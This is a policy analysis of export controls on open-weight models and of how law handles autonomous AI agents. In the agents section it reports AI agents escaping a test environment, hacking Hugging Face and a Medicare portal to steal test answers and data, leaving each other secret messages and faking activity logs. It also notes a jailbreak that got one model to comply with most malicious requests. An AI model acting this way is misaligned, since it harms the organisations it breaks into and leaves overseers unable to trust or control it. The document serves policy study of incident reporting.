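Under the ministry's answers, a company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines is exporting technology and would need a licence. If the company published the same weights to the whole world, it would qualify for the automatic licence. Selling access over the internet does not count as exporting the model. Chinese developers therefore have a legal reason to offer foreigners an online service or publish the weights rather than sell them privately.

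Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax became the first AI companies known to have registered. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The announcement only requires companies to register and does not mention granting rights. If officials start to treat an accepted registration as permission, they will have a licensing system before the catalogue takes effect. Companies must also judge for themselves whether the duty to register covers their technology, so a cautious developer has reason to register everything.

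The account also listed the draft's tests for large models: training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. A model can meet one test and fall far short of another. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model three times as large, trained on the same text, would cross the parameter limit at about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute limit. A developer could stay under the parameter limit by training a smaller model for longer.

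The ranking test is harder for developers to plan around. A model may be in the top ten when its training ends but drop out a few weeks later because rivals have released better ones, and different benchmarks may rank it differently. However, unlike a fixed number, the test keeps pace with the technology.

The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code by itself, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. A good general-purpose coding model can do some of both. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the time the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A successor could qualify for an automatic licence as an open model while having an ability the draft bans from export.

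The ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after comments closed. The registration duty has no fixed end date, so it could last until they publish one.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No review, though officials may add one | Full duties for systemic-risk models; fewer for others under a free licence | Registration now; automatic licence in the draft |
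| Main threshold | Unpublished | 10²⁵ operations | Draft: 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or top ten |
| Models already public | Not restricted, according to press accounts | Released before August 2025: until August 2027 to comply | Outside the draft |

### Investors and the worst case

DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in the week its registration became public. Investors had known since July that Beijing was considering limits, and since 16 October that exporters had to register. Their willingness to invest fits the theory of waiting, in which a firm's worst case matters most. Even if Beijing later stopped open releases, a developer could keep selling online access to its models, because the draft does not restrict such sales.

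One deal is weak evidence, however, and DeepSeek is unusually famous. Investors in open-weight developers also have the more ordinary worry that customers can use the product without paying. Moonshot tries to address this with its licence for large users. Moonshot also stopped accepting new users of its own service for a time because it lacked computing power. Webster thinks limited access to chips helps explain why Chinese firms publish weights, since other people's computers then serve part of the demand. Webster also thinks the attention from publishing weights helps start-ups find money and staff.

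Foreign investors face a more serious legal risk that has little to do with open weights. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded by Chinese entrepreneurs. Officials at the summer meetings also discussed new limits on who may fund Chinese AI companies. The October announcement covers transfers of control, so foreign buyers must now register as well. If a foreign fund decides that it could never sell its stake, the legality of releasing weights hardly matters to it.

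### Users move easily and firms do not

Users can switch to a foreign open model without moving anything abroad. Researchers from MIT and the hosting company Hugging Face reported in November 2025 that Chinese models had made up about 17 percent of open-model downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. The shift toward Chinese models probably happened because leading American companies preferred to sell access to closed models. American law did not cause the shift, since it put no limits on American open releases. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

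Releases have moved less than users have. Meta withheld some models from Europe but did not relocate its developers, and Chinese companies have continued to publish from China, although some Chinese founders have moved abroad. By July 2026 the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had gone abroad had broken export law. These companies may have left to reach foreign investors, customers or chips, and their reasons are hard to separate. If founders keep leaving after the final catalogue settles the rules, unclear law was probably a minor reason.

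### What testing comes with a release

Testing varies much more between companies than between legal systems. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that this version was still below its own threshold for high risk, and published the method. This is the right kind of test for an open model, because a developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

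That September, American officials found that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. OpenAI and DeepSeek both released weights when neither the United States nor China restricted this, so differences in the law on release can't explain the gap.

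Open weights help with disclosure because officials can test the model on their own machines without asking the developer for access or relying on its report, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such testing can't show them the training data or the developer's internal test results, and China's new register will not add much. The main items on its form are the exporter, recipient, destination, technology and its purpose, and expected price. None of these is a safety test, and listing a recipient makes little sense for a file that anyone can download.

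Incidents involving open-weight models are harder to track because the publisher sees only what happens on its own service. A serious incident may come to light through the victim, the company hosting the model or the police. The AI Act's duty to report incidents therefore works less well for these models, which anyone can alter. Regulators could also ask hosting companies to report incidents, and there are few enough large ones for this to be practical.

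### Copies that nobody can recall

Governments have failed to recall software before. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a strong encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. US authorities investigated him for three years over possible breaches of export law and dropped the case in 1996. By 2000 the government had relaxed its controls on published encryption code.

China's draft already reflects this limit by exempting published models, and the American framework reportedly does the same. In the earlier option-value example, a 4 percent chance that nobody could recall a very harmful technology was enough to make a ban better than waiting. For published weights that chance is close to 100 percent, so the choice between a ban and waiting depends on how likely a given release is to cause severe harm.

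Closed models give governments some warning of what open models may be able to do. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. By that estimate, an open model with the hacking skill that Anthropic announced in April 2026 would appear between August and November. Webster reports that the July tests rated the top Chinese models' offensive cyber abilities as significantly behind, which is consistent with the estimate. A government could use the four to seven months to study the closed model, fix the flaws it finds in important systems and decide whether an open equivalent would be tolerable. That is enough time for a 30-day review, but not for a statute that takes 18 months to come into effect.

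The lag between closed and open models may provide less protection than it appears to. A criminal whom a closed model refuses to help may get more use from an open model that is six months older but has no working safeguards. The estimate also does not cover biology, where instructions for making a weapon would stay dangerous no matter how old the model was.

A government that regulates a large open model after its release can still restrict most people's use of it, because few users own the hardware to run it. Most rely on cloud services, which the government can order to remove the model. It can also bar the model from public contracts and ask repositories such as Hugging Face to take it down. Foreign services, well-funded criminals and anyone else who had kept a copy and had the hardware could still run it. As chips improve and developers shrink their models, more people will be able to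 run one at home, so these measures will become less effective.

### Crypto traders and coffee shops

Indian crypto traders can switch to a foreign exchange with a few clicks, as users of open models can to a foreign model, and in both cases a national ban mainly affects people who obey it. But a trader has to keep returning to the exchange that holds the coins, and India used this to make Binance register and pay a fine, even though blocking websites had failed. Someone who has downloaded a model never needs to contact the developer again. Heavy tax explains much of the Indian traders' move to foreign exchanges, whereas people choose Chinese models because they are cheap and capable.

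The American treatment of Kimi K3 closely resembles the Dutch treatment of coffee shops. American companies may use the model openly, while officials claim that its maker, Moonshot, illegally obtained the means to produce it. Coffee shops likewise sell cannabis openly but buy it illegally. The comparison fails on supply. Because coffee shops need fresh cannabis every week, the Dutch government could change the market by licensing growers. Kimi K3 was produced under another country's law, and it needs no resupply. Even if Washington proved its accusation and cut Moonshot off from chips, the published copies would still work.

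### Safe harbour, licensing and free speech

SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, would have created a safe harbour for AI developers. Developers who chose to be certified by state-approved private bodies would have had a defence if someone sued them over an injury. The idea suits open-weight developers in one respect, because they fear liability for what strangers do with a model they no longer control.

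The conditions of a safe harbour for open models would also be easier to check than those the FDA set for stem cell clinics. Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests on the same weights, so a developer that reported false results would risk being caught. But new tools or retraining can make a model more dangerous a year after it passed, and a developer protected from lawsuits would have less reason to care. An end date would not solve this because it would affect only later releases, whereas the FDA could tell clinics to stop when its period of leniency ended. The conditions therefore have to be strict from the start, and should include the kind of hostile retraining that OpenAI did.

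Licensing would let a government block a model before its release, the only time when blocking it fully works. Some bills now before Congress would give officials this kind of power over dangerous models. For open-weight models, the benefit depends on what other countries do. If an American agency blocked an open model no more capable than one already available from China, it would keep almost nothing from attackers and would hurt American developers. Licensing would matter if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

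It would matter more if Beijing also held back its most dangerous models. China's draft would give it the legal means to do so, since it could easily replace an automatic licence with one that officials can refuse. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They have not agreed on open weights, and an agreement would require each to trust the other's tests.

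The free-speech objection is mainly American. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Opponents of licensing argue that weights deserve the same protection, and that requiring a licence before publication is the kind of restraint American courts distrust most. The weak point in this argument is that people can read source code, but nobody can learn what a model does by reading a trillion numbers. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still let a judge forbid its publication because of what it did when run.

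A court would probably treat weights in the second way and ask whether the restriction served an important purpose without suppressing much more speech than necessary. Foreign copies would then weaken the legal case for licensing as well as the practical one, since the government would struggle to show that blocking an American release prevented any harm. A ban on using Chinese models would raise a similar question. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025 largely because the app collected Americans' data. An open model running on an American company's own servers need not send any data to China, so the government would need evidence for some other reason, such as hidden flaws in the model.

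## Autonomous agents

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website without anyone telling it to. The prime minister has since avoided the question of whether anyone broke the law. Disputes over open-weight models are mostly about who may publish a file. Agents raise a different problem because they take actions themselves, and a court usually has to know which person did something before it can decide who pays or who is guilty.

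### The user, the deployer and the developer

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight for under $500, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $5,000. The traveller, the travel company that offers the agent (the deployer) and the developer that trained the underlying model can each plausibly blame the other two. The traveller set the goal but did not choose the ticket. The deployer decided how much the agent could spend but never saw the request. The developer knew about neither the spending limit nor the request.

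Contract law handles this best. A uniform act from 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed the terms, so the airline can probably keep the money. Courts have also been unwilling to let companies avoid responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Thomson Geer, an Australian law firm, warns that an organisation may have to honour contracts that go beyond what it told its agent to do.

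In 2017 a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine let a trading firm's program sell ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that the trades were binding. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known, because the program did only what the programmer had written. That test is harder to apply to an autonomous agent, because its developer trains it instead of writing out its decisions, and finds out what it does only afterward.

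Criminal law depends even more on a person's state of mind. In the summer's best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking but had confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless.

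Recklessness becomes easier to prove once a company knows that its agents escape. A developer that discloses one escape and then runs a similar test with the same safeguards will struggle to claim that the next one was unexpected, so each disclosure may help a prosecutor later.

A new EU directive extends liability for defective products to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property or lost data, and the maker must have put the product on the market. These rules would not have helped this summer's victims of escaped agents, because the known victims are mostly organisations and the agents were in internal tests.

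### Europe's exemption for testing

The EU's AI Act does not define agents, though an agent on sale will usually fit its definition of an AI system. The Commission's voluntary 2025 code for general-purpose models lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The main gap is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model or system on the market.

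The Commission is now testing how far this exemption reaches. It is looking at both the attack on Hugging Face and tests in which Anthropic's model Claude gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that this raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests ask, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

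By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and might open proceedings that month or in January. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers think the exemption protects both companies because the incidents happened during tests. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but in the Act that phrase refers to trials that a developer deliberately holds outside the laboratory to collect data, which does not describe an escape.

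The Act's rules for models provide a better answer. They require developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. OpenAI put GPT-5.6, one of the two models involved, on general sale on 9 July, so the company owed duties for that model at least from then. The argument for covering the other model, which was unreleased, is much weaker. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

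Lawmakers wrote the exemption deliberately, to protect research, but nothing in the record suggests that they meant it to cover break-ins at other companies. The gap in testing is therefore probably not deliberate. On liability, by contrast, there is a shelved draft, which is one of the usual signs of deliberate ambiguity. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, and in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. However, its stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement.

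### American courts and voluntary standards

The US government has mostly relied on older statutes and voluntary standards to govern AI agents. In early 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, then started an initiative to develop standards for them. Officials are also studying how an agent should identify itself and show whom it acts for, but none of these efforts has created binding rules.

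Judges are deciding who may give an agent access to a website. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids access to a computer "without authorization" but does not specify whose authorization counts. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company violated the act by continuing to log in to Facebook, with its users' passwords and consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop from a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary order in Amazon's favor, reasoning that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. About a week later an appeals court put the order on hold.

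If Amazon's view prevails, large websites will be able to decide which agents their customers use, and they could favour their own. Under Perplexity's view, a site would have to admit any agent that a customer sends, however badly it behaves. Congress could choose between these positions or find one in the middle. The statute predates the problem, and there is little sign that Congress has deliberately avoided the question. The federal government has been more deliberate about AI development, as its voluntary review and its opposition to state rules show.

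### China and Singapore

Chinese companies have fought over the same question without going to court. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps. Within days users had trouble logging in to WeChat with it, and ByteDance restricted what the assistant could do.

In March 2026 many people in China began using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a computer. Districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to businesses building on it, while the central authorities warned state banks and government offices against installing it on work computers. By July Beijing had added requirements for agents to the detailed AI rules that Zhao described, and its October draft on exports would restrict some AI hacking tools.

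This resembles the experiments with rural industry that Ang described. The leadership could have stopped the local subsidies, so the looseness looks deliberate. But Beijing took five years to settle its policy on rural enterprises and only a few months to write rules for agents. Officials may have learned a lot in those months, or the security warnings may have hurried them.

Singapore has been the most open about its choice. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator published a framework for agents. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access before deploying it, to make named people responsible for it and have them approve important steps, to test and monitor it, and to tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but it says organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

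Singapore has deliberately chosen not to legislate, and its framework does not promise firms leniency, unlike written toleration policies such as the Dutch coffee-shop rules. Firms there still face less uncertainty than in most other places, because officials have said that the organisation using an agent is answerable. Singapore mostly leaves that organisation and the model's developer to divide any loss by contract.

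### Why California's law did not require a report

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. The agents had been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack.

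California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold".

The law has four categories of incident, and three require at least a bodily injury. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They thought the breach might meet the first two conditions but was least likely to meet the third, because it injured nobody and did little financial damage.

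In July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had given access, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Their findings strengthen the case for deception, but they came more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. A developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether it must report, but reports are meant to let officials decide whether to investigate.

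The law does cover companies' internal use of their own models in one way. According to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), large developers must send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from that use. A company that does little assessment therefore has little to report.

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law define a reportable incident in the same words as SB 53. The New York law gives companies only 72 hours to report one, but it does not take effect until January 2027. It therefore did not apply in the summer of 2026, and it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack even if it had been in force.

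California's gap is partly deliberate. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. That is plausible but not certain, because the bill would have required a report only if an incident increased the risk of a disaster, which OpenAI could also have disputed. Newsom knowingly chose a narrower law, but there is no evidence that he or the legislature wanted to leave escaped agents out.

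### The Medicare breach, day by day

The Australian breach came to light much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

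OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

The table counts from 12 August and shows when OpenAI would have had to report if the American laws had covered the breach.

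| Rule | Position in August 2026 | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force, but probably did not cover the breach | 15 days | 27 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force | 72 hours | 15 August |
| What OpenAI did | No known duty to report | At least 29 days | 10 September |

California's deadline would have brought the email forward by two weeks. But the deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, so it would not have shortened the delay of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed this one.

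Australia's own breach laws did not help, because they require only the organisation whose systems or data are affected to report a breach. Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed. OpenAI had noticed, but as the intruder it had no duty to report under these laws. Most breach-reporting laws share this weakness, because lawmakers did not expect intruders to report themselves.

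### What the companies chose to tell

The Medicare case is better evidence than the Hugging Face case that OpenAI discloses incidents voluntarily. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its involvement for long, whereas Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in almost three months. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune.

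But OpenAI was under pressure by then. California's attorney general had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress were demanding records. The company also controlled much of what outsiders could see. It let METR and Redwood Research examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had dealt with the problem. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed at the time.

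These cases are a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI searched its records and published what it found, so it has the longest list. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but a developer that has not searched its records has nothing to publish. The published cases therefore show that agents have escaped and broken into other systems, but not how often this happens or which company's agents do it most.

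In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that already discloses incidents gains from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. This helps explain why OpenAI dropped its opposition so quickly, though the request may still be sincere.

### Australia changes course

Until the breach, Australia had chosen not to write special rules for AI. It had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses in 2024 but later abandoned them, a decision criticised in July by a University of Technology Sydney newsletter (UTS, 2026). In December 2025 the government said it would rely on existing laws and regulators instead, according to Thomson Geer. The absence of agent rules was therefore deliberate, but ministers did not see it as ambiguity because they expected existing law to be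 enough.

That position lasted about nine months. In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" tell the government about cybersecurity incidents.

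The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit a crime if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in, which is the main obstacle under present law. Courts would have to decide what steps are reasonable for a technology whose behaviour surprises its own developers. An early prosecution would probably depend on what other laboratories were doing at the time, so the offence would work better if regulators had published some expectations first.

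The recommendation on reporting is more cautious than the ministers' announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post, quotes the recommendation, which advises the government to "consider" mandatory reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The laws are due in 2027. Australia has not published the full review, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

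California also acted in September, when Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In both places, a period without strict rules made later laws easier to pass, because the incidents gave legislators specific harms to point to and the agent industry had not yet won a loyal public as Uber had. Neither government had planned to learn this way, and much of the evidence came from a company's search of its own records, which no law had required.

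### Manus leaves China

In the Manus case, an agent company moved abroad and a government tried to bring it back. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025 as an agent that could browse the web and write reports by itself. That summer the company became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China.

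Manus seems to have moved to Singapore to raise money. Two months after the launch, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that re-incorporating in Singapore let the company get round American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. Those limits were published rules. China had no specific rules on agents at the time, and nothing suggests that this led the founders to leave.

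Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025 and said the deal complied with the law. Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost at once. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, they stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with the company by June. In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the sale.

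The founders were back in control by September, but ownership was still unresolved. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent, a Chinese company, the largest shareholder in Manus, which had left China to reach American capital.

Manus moved its registration, offices and some of its staff, but Beijing could still undo the sale because the founders and the technology had come from China. This supports the claim that a state can step in late, even across a border. The late intervention also harmed Meta, which lost an acquisition, and users, who lost work. Neither could have learned from an existing rule that a Singapore company needed Beijing's consent to sell itself. The registration duty that China announced in October makes this clearer.

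Some later founders may stay in China because leaving did not protect Manus. Others may leave earlier, before they have built anything that Beijing could claim. Only the second response would add to the number of firms moving abroad, and there are no figures yet on either response.

### Why the label matters, as it did for Tesla

In California, Tesla kept its city-driving feature out of the state's reports on self-driving cars by classifying it as driver assistance. For agents, the label that matters is "test". The EU exempts testing before a product goes on the market, and SB 53 excludes deception that a test was designed to produce. In both industries, the company decides how to describe what it is doing, and that description affects whether it has to report.

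Customers use driver-assistance systems on the road, whereas a developer's most capable agents usually run inside the company first, sometimes with their safeguards off. Arnold and Llerena therefore want reporting laws to cover unreleased models. A law that applied only from the point of sale would miss the period when most of the known break-outs happened.

The US government largely solved the labelling problem for cars with its 2021 crash order, which bases reporting on visible events such as an airbag opening. An equivalent rule for agents could require a report whenever an agent gets into a computer outside its developer's control without the owner's permission. The company would not have to decide whether the agent was deceptive or whether a catastrophe had become more likely. The rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the German website.

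A reporting requirement would still leave the problem that Ford's crashes exposed, since a company can report only what it notices. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and severe penalties for late reports might discourage such reviews. Officials could require developers to keep logs and review them every few months, and treat problems found this way more leniently than those the company already knew about.

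### Which view the record favours

The strongest argument for leaving the law unsettled is that the known damage has been small and officials now understand agents better than they did in May. Developers can also stop their own agents but can't recall published weights, so waiting has been less dangerous with agents than it would be with a very harmful open model. But there is little sign that uncertainty made developers careful. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that supports stricter rules, told Mission Local that OpenAI carried on as usual after its early warnings. If he is right, the possibility of government action was too remote to change what the company did.

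California's experience is a warning for supporters of clear rules, because the state wrote one before any agent had escaped and chose the wrong trigger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026, Carnegie Endowment) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before firmer rules, and accepts that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. That is the right purpose, but in its first summer the law did not require a report of the most important incident. A legislature can fix this by broadening the duty to report, without first settling who is liable for an agent or whether a website may refuse one.

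Written toleration has hardly been tried. Singapore's framework does not promise leniency, and the EU's sandboxes were still getting started when the agents escaped. A version that would suit agents well is a promise by regulators that if a company reports promptly and honestly, they will not use the report as evidence against it, as American aviation regulators do for pilots. The promise could end after two years unless the reports proved useful. It should not cover liability for the harm itself, or a developer could protect itself from a lawsuit by Hugging Face just by reporting quickly.

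The record so far therefore supports clear rules on reporting. It gives much less reason to rush rules on liability or access to websites, where courts are still producing useful cases. But the record is thin, since it covers about half a year, most of the known incidents come from one company, and no agent is known to have caused serious injury. A single disaster would strengthen the case for licensing agents before anyone runs them, even in tests, and a reporting rule like California's would do nothing to prevent one.
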